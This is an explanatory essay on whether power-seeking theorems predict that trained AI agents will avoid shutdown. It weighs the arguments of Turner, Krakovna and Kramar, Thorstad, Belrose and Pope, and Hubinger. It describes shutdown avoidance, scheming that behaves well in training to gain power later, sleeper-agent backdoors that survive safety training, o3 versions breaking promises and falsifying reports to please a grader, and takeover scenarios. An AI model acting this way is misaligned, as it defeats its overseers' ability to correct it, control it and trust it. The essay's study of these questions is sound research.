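| | "Go right" weight | "Go to coin" weight | Goes right if coin is on the right | Goes right if coin is on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| After 1 rewarded move | 0.5 | 0.1 | 63% | 62% |
| After about 180 | 5 | 1 | 99.5% | 99.2% |

The reward of 10 only set the size of the training updates. The finished network doesn't store that number or estimate how good any outcome would be. A larger network might make such estimates, but the update rule doesn't require them, because it strengthens whatever produced the rewarded action.

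In Turner's example, a person presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever made the robot notice the trash and pick it up. Later, the robot works out what the button does. Turner saw no reason for it to seize the button, since a desire for button presses had played no part in the actions that training reinforced. The robot might even avoid the button, because if it cares about tidying, it could foresee that pressing the button would make it care about pressing buttons and leave the trash on the floor.

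Turner argued that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, just as evolution selected humans for passing on their genes without making humans pursue this. Selection for reward is also equally strong selection for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in every level, training favours "reach the red object" just as much as pursuing reward. Turner was also unpersuaded by textbook proofs that some algorithms converge on the policy with the most reward, because they assume an agent that explores everything, and a real robot that tried every action once would soon destroy itself.

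The argument is weaker for agents that plan ahead. The writer Gwern objects that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of algorithms, according to a forum question titled *when is reward ever the optimization target*. Turner agreed that this is true of AIXI, which explicitly calculates expected reward. He did not expect it to be true of a system that searches through possible moves and evaluates them with a neural network, and guessed that it depends on how much of the computation is search at the moment of acting. An agent that did most of its computation by searching for states that a learned function scores highly would come close to fitting Krakovna and Kramar's assumption literally.

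### The critic and the wall

Krakovna offered to use utility functions instead of reward functions, and said these would be equivalent to value functions here. Turner replied that in practice a network's policy doesn't always follow its value function. He cited the CoinRun agent that walked through the end wall even though its critic gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall.

In this kind of training, the actor, which chooses actions, learns to do what the critic rates highly, so the two should have agreed. An actor that shared the critic's values would have stopped at the wall, or come back to it after passing through. Langosco and colleagues describe what the actor learned instead as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", and attribute the mismatch to the different inductive biases of the actor and critic. They also point out that an actor could pursue the wrong thing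 even if its critic had learned the true values.

So the one part of this agent built to predict reward did not control what the agent did in a new situation. A commenter named Daniel thought Turner was drawing the wrong lesson from this. He argued that modeling an agent with a value function only requires its actions to be consistent with *some* value function, which need not be the output of the part engineers call the critic. On this view, the critic's failure to control the agent's actions doesn't show that no value function fits them.

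Daniel seems to be right on this point, because Krakovna and Kramar's theorem is about what an agent does. The critic helps train the actor, but the actor alone chooses the actions, and "go right" describes the actor well whatever the critic outputs.

### Acting as if

Daniel claimed more generally that a policy can be optimal for a reward function that the network doesn't store anywhere. Similarly, in decision theory, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function, but their theorem doesn't imply that the agent stores this function. Daniel thought that Krakovna and Kramar could delete every mention of internal representations and keep their result.

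Krakovna agreed. She was happy to count implicit representations of features of the world, such as circuits that respond to cheese in a maze-solving network, and had never meant that the network explicitly computes a number for every observation. The paper refers to "internal representations of favored and disfavored outcomes", while the forum version now assumes only some implicit representation of desired features or concepts.

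The proof never uses the network's representations, but it does require the agent to act optimally for the *same* reward function in training and in the new situation. Success in training can only establish that the agent does so in training. A stored goal that the network used everywhere would explain why the agent should also do so in the new situation. Without such a goal, we would be assuming something about behaviour that nobody has yet observed.

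It is also easy to find a reward function that fits the agent's behaviour. If every state has reward 0, every policy is optimal. If rewards can depend on actions, and the agent always takes the same action in the same state, then giving 1 to each action it would take and 0 to all others makes its policy the only optimal one. Turner accepted that one can nearly always rationalize behaviour like this after the fact. He wanted to know how much probability a description assigns to the behaviour before anyone has seen it.

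If an agent plays ten new CoinRun levels and goes either left or right in each, there are 1,024 possible sequences of choices. The goal "go right" predicts one of them, and so does "get the coin" once we know where the coins are. The claim that the agent maximizes some reward function is compatible with all 1,024, because each new level consists of new states, whose rewards can be anything.

Krakovna and Kramar's version excludes some behaviour because their rewards depend only on states. Take a robot that could stay in any of three rooms but circles through them forever. This is optimal only if all three rooms have the same reward, because otherwise the robot would do better to stay in the best one. After watching a robot circle like this and testing it in different surroundings, one could conclude that no interesting reward function of this kind describes it. A utility function over the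 robot's whole history could easily describe it, but as Turner said on AXRP, goals of that kind produce no tendency to keep options open. So a defender of the theorem can't secure the assumption by defining goals so broadly that every network has one. The prediction about shutdown comes from the narrow definition, in which rewards depend only on states, and whether trained networks fit that definition is an empirical question.

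One could test this as Langosco and colleagues did, by asking whether a goal or an unoptimized rule better explains an agent's path. Their grid world had a short list of possible goals, one for each accessible square. Under the goal hypothesis, the probability of a path is an average over all the goals on the list, so adding thousands of contrived goals would usually make the hypothesis do worse on simple behaviour. They concede that it is generally hard to choose a prior probability for each goal, and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

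Krakovna had a good answer to part of this. She agreed that the training-compatible set doesn't predict an agent's general behavior in new situations, but replied that the paper's title claims only that *power-seeking* can be predictive. Turner conceded the point and said he had mixed up "probable" and "predictive" in the title. He agreed that avoiding shutdown is predictable given the assumptions, but denied that either this assumption or the separate one, that training draws a goal at random, is probable.

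### Shards

According to shard theory, Turner's own account of trained agents, training builds up many motivations, or shards, rather than one goal. Each shard affects decisions only in some contexts. The robot with the trash can might have one shard that becomes active when trash is in view and another that becomes active when its battery is low. The shards jointly influence each decision, and how much each one counts depends on the circumstances. The robot's priorities can therefore change halfway through a task as it moves around, and there may be no simple reward function that describes them.

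Krakovna found shard theory promising but couldn't tell what it claimed. She asked whether a shard is a policy, a utility function restricted to a certain context, or something else. Without a definition, nobody can say whether shards conflict with her theorem, since a shard might be a small agent with its own utility function that becomes active in certain situations. She thought it a bad sign that somebody outside Turner's team had written the clearest summary of the theory. Turner agreed that the theory needed more precision and said he had no better formalism. But he preferred a correct informal theory to an incorrect formal one, and he thought informal ideas could still make testable predictions.

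She also guessed that shards would hardly affect her proof. She reasoned that the agent would have several training-compatible goals and pursue different ones in different situations, which a random choice of goal already covers. If some shards led to suboptimal behaviour in training, the set of compatible goals would be larger, but the proof only needs the set to stay the same when one rearranges the rewards of unvisited states. Turner didn't accept this, because he doubted that realistic goal pursuit has to look like maximizing a discounted sum.

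Krakovna's argument works if the shard that is active at the switch keeps controlling behaviour afterwards. If it doesn't, the reward swap that the proof relies on can fail. Suppose the hallway robot has a γ of 0.9, a reward of 5 for being off and a reward of 4 for each step in the workshop. With a single goal, it enters the workshop, which is worth 40. But if another motivation takes over as soon as it leaves the hallway, it might have only an even chance of spending one step in the workshop before leaving for good. A robot that foresees this expects 2 from leaving the hallway, so it presses the switch. If we swap the two rewards, it expects 2.5 from leaving and 4 from being off, so it still presses the switch. A robot that doesn't foresee its change of priorities leaves the hallway in both cases. The proof doesn't cover such changes because it assumes that an agent with a good plan will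 carry it out.

An agent made of shards could still resist being switched off. If a robot reaches its off switch with trash in view and a strong motivation to clear it away, the robot has a reason to avoid shutdown, because pressing the switch would leave the trash where it is. Krakovna's informal view was that staying in control of one's situation is useful for most goals that depend on context, though she did not see how to make this precise.

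Turner doesn't disagree with that conclusion, but he thought the DeepMind post contained no valid argument for it. He wrote that he still expects instrumental convergence from agentic systems whose goals are encoded in shards, and that he considers the probability of power-seeking reasonably large. He has since proposed a different argument for the same worry. Many tasks involve gaining some kind of power, so training on them reinforces behaviour that gains it, and there is a decent chance that some of the reinforced motivations will favour power for the AI's own sake. The agent that collected keys it had no use for looks like a small example. This argument doesn't depend on what most possible goals have in common, so counting goals can't support or refute it.

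### Turner's change of mind

Turner took some of the blame for the assumption he was criticizing. Krakovna and Kramar had represented goals as reward functions because his papers did, and he now believed that describing goals this way makes people worse at reasoning about real trained systems. He said he regretted each of the thousands of hours he had spent on the power-seeking work and sometimes fantasized about retracting one or both papers.

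Turner had heard a similar criticism years earlier, in an online discussion of his first results. Another researcher told him that it was a mistake to think about optimal policies at all. The best policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complicated and need infinite computing power, and the best policy for a small MDP is more like a cheat sheet than a skill. The critic also suggested that neural networks might be very good at learning rules of conduct and very bad at learning to plan. If so, training on almost any reward would produce agents that did well without developing instrumental aims. Turner defended his approach as being like a physicist's spherical cow, a simple model to which one adds the important differences later. The critic replied that some simple models describe a different phenomenon altogether.

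Turner later added a note to that discussion, saying that the critic had been very right about optimal policies and that failing to listen had been a serious error that made his work much less impactful. He still thinks we can learn something interesting from the theorems about agents that plan using an internal utility function. The theorems might therefore apply to some trained networks, if those networks turn out to plan in something like this way.

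### What later experiments found

Some trained networks do, at least in the weak sense that Krakovna had in mind. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through mazes written out as text. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activations, and recovered a rough map with the positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. Before the model reasoned in words, its activations held more information about the overall layout and longer plans, and afterwards they held more about the next move. Rotating or mirroring a maze did not significantly change the model's performance. However, the prompt stated the model's goal, so the experiment reveals little about the goals that training itself produces.

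The model's behaviour didn't quite match the goal it had been given, either. When it needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. A shard theorist could call this a motivation triggered by seeing a key, while someone who describes goals as reward functions could add a small reward for keys. Both descriptions fit once the result is known, which is the difficulty Turner raised. Arghal and colleagues conclude that finding out what a model is pursuing requires looking inside it as well as at its behaviour.

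Turner has revised part of his case that trained agents won't mainly pursue reward. In 2022 he argued that an agent has no thoughts about reward early in training, so training has none to reinforce. He withdrew this argument for language models in 2025, because they have already read about reward when reinforcement learning begins and may have thoughts about it that training could strengthen. He maintained that gaming a test, for instance by hard-coding the expected answers, is different from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. He predicted that ordinary training would not spontaneously produce a system that pursues reward for its own sake. To prove him wrong, a system would have to prefer reward without task completion to task completion without reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and also try to influence the reward signal itself.

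Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes about the preferences of its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it does. Telling a model directly what the grader likes could make it suspect a test, so they fine-tuned copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described the grader's preferences. The documents always gave somebody else the opposite preference, because otherwise a model that followed the grader might just have inferred that its users wanted the same thing.

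They applied this to versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training. In one experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise.

| | Grader rewards completing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task completed |
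|---|---|---|
| Early version breaks its promise | 40% | 24% |
| Late version breaks its promise | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence on trivial matters, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks, also grew during training. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the balance between them changed much less. The growth in the grader's influence was clear in some kinds of task and uncertain in others. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known party and tested whether the method could identify it. It mostly could, but a model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

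None of this meets Turner's conditions. The model broke its promise to complete the task, and it didn't tamper with its reward. The definition also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to get something else. Still, Turner had expected reward to be at most a secondary motive, and in the late version it determined the model's choice most of the time.

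There is also evidence that such a motive can have a basis inside the network. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal representations of the grader in its model Claude Fable 5, and that pushing the model's activations away from them changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Unlike the CoinRun critic, these representations affect what the model does. But they represent what somebody else will approve of, and Krakovna and Kramar's proof requires a fixed ranking of states that carries over to places the agent has never been. A model that follows its grader would presumably accept or resist shutdown depending on which it predicted the grader would reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that the approval such a model pursues is undefined where there is no grader at all.

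## Does counting compatible goals tell us which one training will produce?

Suppose a trained agent does have the kind of goal the theorem needs. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks this goal at random from the training-compatible set. They call this a simplification, but their argument gives no other basis for inferring the probability that a trained agent will avoid shutdown from the share of goals that would lead it to do so.

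A literally uniform draw is impossible if rewards have no upper limit. It would have to make a reward between 0 and 1 exactly as likely as one between 1 and 2, or between 2 and 3, and so on without end. The probabilities of these ranges must add up to 1, but their sum is infinite if each is above zero, and zero if each is zero. The weaker assumption that each goal is exactly as likely as its rearrangements avoids this problem.

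One can also work out how far training may depart from this equality before the majority disappears. Suppose that training is k times as likely to produce a goal that favours shutdown as it is to produce any rearrangement of that goal that doesn't. With n recurrent states, the guaranteed probability of avoiding shutdown falls from n/(n + 1) to n/(n + k):

| k | Guarantee with 3 recurrent states | Guarantee with 99 recurrent states |
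|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 99% |
| 10 | 23% | 91% |
| 100 | 3% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 9% |

So the theorem can still hold with some bias towards shutdown, especially in a large environment. Whether a factor of a hundred is a demanding requirement depends on how strongly training favours some goals over others.

### The mouse and the top-right corner

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Turner, closely studied one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. The network steers a mouse through a maze and receives an image of the whole maze at every step. During training, it got a reward when the mouse reached a piece of cheese, which was always in the 5 × 5 block of squares in the top-right corner. In the tests, the cheese could be anywhere in the maze.

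Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and another to the top-right corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In many of the others it went to the corner, and in some it went to neither. Three distances helped predict what it would do: from the cheese to the corner, from the fork to the cheese in steps, and from the fork to the cheese in a straight line. Using these, they correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese in 82.4% of cases, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps. This is odd if the agent's only goal is to reach the cheese soon, since the mouse can't walk through walls.

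A goal drawn at random from the training-compatible set would almost never predict this behaviour. During training, the network never visited a maze with the cheese outside the corner, so a compatible goal can put its highest reward on any square in such a maze. Turner gives the example of a goal that agrees with the training reward in every training maze but rewards only the bottom-left square in other mazes. If we ignore the walls and pick the highest-reward square at random in the largest mazes, which are 25 × 25 squares, it will be the cheese or in the top-right block about 4% of the time. The pick is independent for each new maze, so the chance of this happening in ten mazes in a row is about one in 64 trillion.

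Turner's informal theory did much better. Before seeing any results, he predicted that the mouse would tend to go to the top-right region and look for cheese more strongly once it was there, because training had reinforced those habits. The team also expected the mouse to be less interested in cheese when the fork was far from the corner, but after controlling for the other distances, they found the opposite.

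The possible targets also differed in how easily the network could be steered toward them. Mini and colleagues could often send the mouse to a place they chose, as if the cheese were there, by changing one of the 32,768 numbers at a layer about halfway through the network. This worked less well the further the place was from the route to the top-right corner.

### Predicting only the choice about shutdown

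Krakovna replies that power-seeking may be predictable even if the rest of an agent's behaviour isn't, which is reasonable in principle. You can be fairly sure that a stranger on a railway platform won't tear up their ticket, even if you have no idea where they are going. But her reply works only if training doesn't push the agent strongly towards shutdown, whatever else it does to the agent's goals.

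The maze gives us a rough check on this, because the game ends when the mouse reaches the cheese. A mouse standing next to the cheese in a new maze has one action that ends the game and others that let it keep moving among squares it can return to. This fits the theorem's shutdown setting if we count the end of this maze as a new state and ignore any time limit. With 99 squares to return to and a high enough γ, a mouse with a randomly drawn goal would eat the cheese at most 1% of the time. The trained mouse ate it in 71.4% of the mazes with a fork. The formula above gives that result only if k is about 250 or more.

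A defender of the theorem could answer that it doesn't apply here, because the end of every maze is the same state and the network reached that state constantly in training. That is fair, but someone then has to decide which new states resemble old ones before counting anything, and that depends on how the network generalizes. Training also rewarded eating cheese, so the result is weak evidence about an off switch that an agent has never used, but it does show that a network's biases can easily outweigh a majority of 99 to one.

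### What the same argument predicts about addition

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) makes the most general attack on this way of reasoning. It criticizes an argument in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on scheming, which means behaving well in training in order to gain power later. According to that argument, almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to scheme, whereas an AI that behaves well for other reasons needs a fairly specific goal. In this sense there are "more" schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, so we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

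Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn to add. They describe a published experiment in which a network was trained on 992 addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers. A function that gets the 992 training problems right can give any answer to each of the others, so nearly all such functions are useless outside the training set. An estimated one in about 10 to the power of 185 million would get more than half of the remaining problems right. Yet networks trained on this task do generalize to new problems.

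Networks can represent the useless functions. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by rewarding a network for failing on examples outside its training set. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on anything else, and their weights were usually close to those of good networks. In Belrose and Pope's example, ordinary training passed through a region full of these bad networks and ended at a network that was right on 98.5% of new examples.

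Turner made the same argument in a 2024 essay, where he called the counting arguments in two of his own earlier papers irrelevant. His conclusion covered only language models that learn to predict text and then receive a little training from human feedback. He excluded systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous. When someone asked him about very long reinforcement learning on outcomes in rich environments, he agreed that this could be a very bad idea and might well produce an agent with far-reaching aims. That kind of training is closer to Krakovna and Kramar's setting and to how developers now train reasoning models.

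Still, the bias in the addition example, 10 to the power of 185 million, is far larger than the theorem's majorities of three to one or 99 to one. If even a small part of such a bias affects shutdown, it could move the probability of avoiding shutdown close to zero or close to one, depending on its direction.

### Which things are equally likely?

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake in counting goals to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any. They say the rule works for dice because people make dice to land on each side equally often, but that in other cases the probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities.

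A classic illustration is Bertrand's paradox, which *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) applies to predictions about AI. If a triangle with three equal sides has its corners on a circle, how likely is a random straight line from edge to edge of the circle to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If we choose the two ends at random, the probability is 1/3.
- If we choose a random point along a random radius and draw the line through it at right angles, the probability is 1/2.
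- If we choose the midpoint at random from the whole disc, the probability is 1/4.

All three methods treat the possibilities "equally", and the question has no answer until somebody specifies how the line is drawn. For a trained agent, the training process corresponds to the method of drawing the line.

The same problem arises for shutdown when Thorstad replaces the off state with Dreamland, a network of harmless states. The robot with three rooms chose a Dreamland of nine states three times out of four, because each state was equally likely to be its favourite. If we treat Dreamland as one option because its states are so alike, the same robot in the same building goes there only one time in four. To choose between these answers, we need to know whether a neural network would learn to value the nine states separately, and we can't learn that from the theorem.

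Counting possible outcomes can obscure how much the process that produces them matters. The discussion below *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* includes a biological example. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would give it legs, since most would produce blobs of brain tissue. Yet evolution routinely produces clever animals with legs. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* still treats counting as some evidence, but as weaker evidence the further the count is from how developers actually train these systems. A critic in the discussion largely agreed. He thought the chance that a network with random weights would be both superintelligent and friendly was astronomically small, but that training on human text and then on feedback might raise it to around 50%, so his estimate depends almost entirely on the effect of training.

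### Counting networks instead of functions

In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed that counting functions makes no sense, but said this was never the argument he had in mind. He argued for counting the ways of *implementing* a function instead, such as the settings of a network's weights that produce it.

Suppose every program is 20 bits long. If a simple function needs only 5 bits, the other 15 can be anything, so 32,768 different programs compute it. If a complicated function needs 15 bits, only 32 programs compute it, so a program picked at random is 1,024 times as likely to compute the simple function. Counting programs is therefore much the same as favouring simplicity, as Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, pointed out in reply to Belrose and Pope. It also gives the right answer about addition, because the rule for adding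 is far simpler than a list of 100 million arbitrary answers.

CoinRun supports this version too, as another reader of the essay observed, because adding a few training levels with the coin in a random place was enough to improve the agent's behaviour. A vast number of bizarre goals would have fitted those extra levels as well as "get the coin" did, and a network could have learned any of them. The goals compatible with training therefore allow almost as wide a range of behaviour in unseen levels after the change as before it. If training drew uniformly from those goals, we would have no reason to expect the improvement, but we would if it favoured simple ones.

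But once we weight goals by simplicity, rearranged goals are no longer equally likely, and the theorem's majority can vanish. Suppose a robot can reach 99 rooms or switch itself off, and its goal is to be in one particular state, either a certain room or off. There are 99 room goals and one off goal. Suppose also that describing "off" takes one word, while describing a room takes an equally short word plus a number from 1 to 99. The number adds about 6.6 bits, which makes each room goal 1/99 as likely as the off goal. The room goals together are then as likely as the off goal, so the robot has an even chance of pressing its off switch.

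This depends on the language used to describe goals. If the network has no ready concept of being off, the goal of being off might take the longest description of all, and the robot would be almost certain to stay on. Simple goals can also be about kinds of things rather than particular places. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, rewards for types of item still favoured leaving the first room. If the goals that are simple for networks to represent are mostly about things an agent can get only while it is running, simplicity will favour avoiding shutdown. But the size of the majority will then depend on the network's concepts, and may depend little on n.

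Byrnes suggested how something like the random draw could come back. "The goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness", so the simplest design might be a general ability to pursue goals, with a slot for the goal that training leaves to chance. Counting the goals that could go in the slot would then be reasonable. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would build such a slot, because a system that could pursue any goal equally well would have to keep track of information that is useless for its present goal, and it couldn't take shortcuts that work only for that goal. In practice, they say, networks trained as a whole for a task usually do better than networks assembled from reusable parts. The maze network is somewhere in between, since changing a few of its internal signals can redirect it, but only to some places and not reliably.

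Nobody has carried out the count that Hubinger recommends. He said that researchers don't understand the space of network weights well enough to do it effectively, and Turner agreed. Turner also noted some evidence that the share of weight settings that produce a function is a good guide to how likely training is to find that function, so the idea isn't hopeless. Belrose proposed doing the calculation with the neural network Gaussian process, an existing mathematical description of very wide networks. Hubinger liked the suggestion but warned that it is hard to draw conclusions about deception from such low-level mathematics. The same is presumably true of shutdown. Until someone does the count, the claim that more networks avoid shutdown than accept it is a guess.

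### Could the agent easily have had other values?

Thorstad has a further objection, which applies even if everyone agrees on how to divide up the states. In Turner and colleagues' two-room environment, an agent that values being off at 3 and no other state at more than 2 will shut down. Most rearrangements of its values would have kept it running, but the agent acts on the values it actually has. The count matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with those other values, for instance if the developers had trained it slightly differently.

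For some learners, counting compatible goals clearly doesn't tell us which one training will produce. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it isn't mere luck that his values aren't swapped. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, there are 24 ways to assign the four values to the four outcomes, and in 18 of them he would commit some crime. That is the same three-to-one majority as for the robot with three rooms, but we can't infer from it how likely he is to commit a crime. He thinks that an intelligent agent with a reasonable, though imperfect, ability to learn values from reasonable training would be in a similar position.

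The objection needs some adjusting for Krakovna and Kramar's theorem, which rearranges only the values of states the agent never visited. If the agent had met old ladies in training, what it did would constrain its values for helping and robbing them there. The theorem leaves open whether it would treat an old lady in a new town the same way. Thorstad expects that it would, and that such failures of generalization become rarer as systems grow more capable and learn from a wider range of situations. An agent in a simple game may hoard keys it can't use, but any current language model can explain why this is a mistake. When Thorstad gave GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

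That is weaker evidence than it looks. The late version of o3 broke its promises when it believed that its grader wanted the task completed, yet it could presumably have explained why people should keep promises. Ngo and colleagues make the general point that a model can understand what developers want without sharing that goal. The training algorithm, not the model, selects the model's goals. It selects them for high reward and for whatever its biases favour, such as simplicity, and neither guarantees that people will like the result. Thorstad's comparison with a decent person leaves out how that person became decent, which is the point in dispute.

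### Training that reinforces power-seeking

Ngo and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that an agent is more likely to learn a goal if it is consistently correlated with reward across many tasks. Their argument therefore doesn't assume that training picks a compatible goal at random. On this view, the worrying goals are the ones that training keeps strengthening. One candidate is gathering resources. Another is being convincing, because people who give feedback on a model's answers sometimes reward it for agreeing with their false beliefs. Simply penalizing power-seeking may not help much, since the penalties could teach an agent to seek power only when nobody is watching.

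They also describe how training could end up protecting almost any long-term goal. Imagine an agent whose goal calls for one action while its trainers reward another. If it cares only about the next step, it takes the action it prefers, gets a low reward, and training changes it until it stops. If it instead cares about the distant future and knows that it is in training, it has reason to take the rewarded action, because people will then be more likely to trust it and use it, and training will be less likely to alter its goal. So it does what the trainers want throughout, and training leaves its goal in place. If this happened, training would favour agents that are patient and aware of their situation, whatever their ultimate goals. The shutdown theorem also requires an agent's goal to be patient, in the form of a high γ.

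The theorem doesn't cover an agent that behaves well so that people will deploy it, though, for the same reason that it fails for the robot with the unopened one-way door. The agent believes it will leave training for deployment, and its good behaviour depends on what it expects to find there. The argument from training and the argument from counting are therefore separate, and an objection to one may not affect the other.

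Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment by Hubinger and others as evidence that such behaviour could last. Hubinger and others trained language models to behave well when the date in the prompt indicated training and badly when it indicated deployment. In the largest models, the bad behaviour often survived further safety training. Because the researchers deliberately trained the models to behave this way, the experiment shows that training can fail to remove a hidden aim, but not whether training would create one unintentionally.

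Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI at perhaps 0.1% or less. They argue that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to a subtle sign that it is no longer in a test. Their estimate seems far too confident for an argument about a general tendency, particularly as language models already respond very differently to prompts that differ by one instruction. Ngo and colleagues had already argued that an agent with long-term plans would have a reason to look for even a small difference between training and deployment, because the difference would matter a great deal to it.

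Simplicity doesn't clearly favour either side. Ngo and colleagues suggest that networks may learn far-reaching goals because a goal with fewer restrictions is simpler. "Follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English", and InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained mainly to follow English instructions, also followed them in French. But this is an example of obedience generalizing. An agent that had learned to stop when asked might do so in new situations for the same reason, which is what Thorstad expects.

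### What each side would have to show

To apply the figure of n/(n + 1) to real agents, one would have to show that training doesn't favour goals compatible with shutdown by anything like a factor of n. Researchers could test this by training many networks from different random starting weights on a task without an off switch, then putting them in new buildings that have one. Some buildings would have three rooms and others 99. If the theorem's assumptions hold, at least three-quarters of the networks should avoid the switch in the small buildings and at least 99% in the large ones. If 60% avoided it regardless of the number of rooms, counting goals would be the wrong way to predict the networks' behaviour, even though most of them avoided the switch.

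Critics who show that a count is unreliable remove a reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown, but they don't give a reason to expect agents to accept it. Turner likewise says he did not intend his essay as an argument that alignment is easy. To predict confidently that trained agents will let people switch them off, critics would also need evidence of a bias toward accepting shutdown. For Thorstad's version, the relevant evidence would be agents that learned to accept shutdown in some situations and kept accepting it in very different ones, including when it kept them from achieving a goal.

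Ngo and colleagues' case lacks an example of an agent that develops a long-term goal in ordinary training, without anyone deliberately giving it that goal, and then earns rewards in order to advance it. Showing that an agent behaves well in training and badly afterwards would not be enough, because an agent that had merely learned the wrong habit, like the mouse that heads for the top-right corner, would do the same.

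## Is avoiding shutdown the same as seeking power over people?

In its new situation, Krakovna and Kramar's agent can either shut down or do something else. If the robot with three rooms ignores its switch and stays in the kitchen forever, it has avoided shutdown. It has also sought power in Turner and colleagues' sense, since staying on keeps its options open, but it has gained no power over people, because nobody else is in the building. People who worry about power-seeking AI usually mean machines taking control away from humanity, which is much worse.

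### The argument the theorems are meant to support

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out that worry in six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. By 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems.
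3. It will be much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

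Carlsmith put the probability of such a catastrophe at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

The power-seeking theorems are relevant to Carlsmith's third and fourth premises. He supports these by arguing that power is useful for achieving objectives almost by definition, so a capable planner with a bad objective will by default have a reason to seek it. To show that a system can have a bad objective without seeking power, he describes one that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, supplies only one of two towns. This may do a lot of harm, but the system would be seeking power only if it did something like hack into extra computers to plan its deliveries, or resist people who tried to take it off the grid. So Carlsmith also thinks avoiding shutdown can be a form of power-seeking. But he adds that some forms of power-seeking are not particularly worrying,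 and his fifth premise requires far more than a system that avoids shutdown.

### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

Thorstad separates three claims that people tend to run together under the name "instrumental convergence":

- Some things, such as power, would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

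In stating the thesis, Bostrom makes the first two claims and presents the second as a consequence of the first. Thorstad objects that the first is about goals and the second is about agents, which usually have several goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The third claim is even stronger. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world.

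Suppose a cleaning robot values each clean building at 1 and the disempowerment of humanity at −1,000. It wouldn't take over the world to clean 200 more buildings, although the extra power would be useful, but it would to clean a million more. Thorstad calls the second case "rapid swamping", in which an agent values some goal so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the loss to humanity. An agent might also give that loss far too little weight to begin with. He thinks the argument depends on agents having a flaw this large, and that a small misalignment, such as caring slightly too much about people drinking green tea, wouldn't be enough. But the robot example suggests that swamping could be common among agents whose goals have no upper limit, since enough clean buildings would outweigh the robot's fixed aversion to taking over.

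Carlsmith anticipated the comparison with people. He thinks most people don't seek great power because it is rarely worth the effort, given their abilities and the laws and competitors they face. Few try to start a billion-dollar company, but most would surely cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Picking up the cheque harms nobody, though. Thorstad's bank robbery is a better test because the power is easy to get and taking it harms someone else.

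### Does the theorem support the third claim?

Thorstad's main objection is that the theorems give a reason to think agents will avoid being switched off, while the argument for catastrophe needs a reason to think they will try to disempower humanity. He sees shutdown avoidance as mostly relevant to a later step. A theorem about it would help to answer the objection that people could just turn off an agent that was trying to take over, but it wouldn't explain why the agent was trying to do so. An earlier version of his paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), lists Krakovna and Kramar's result among those with this problem.

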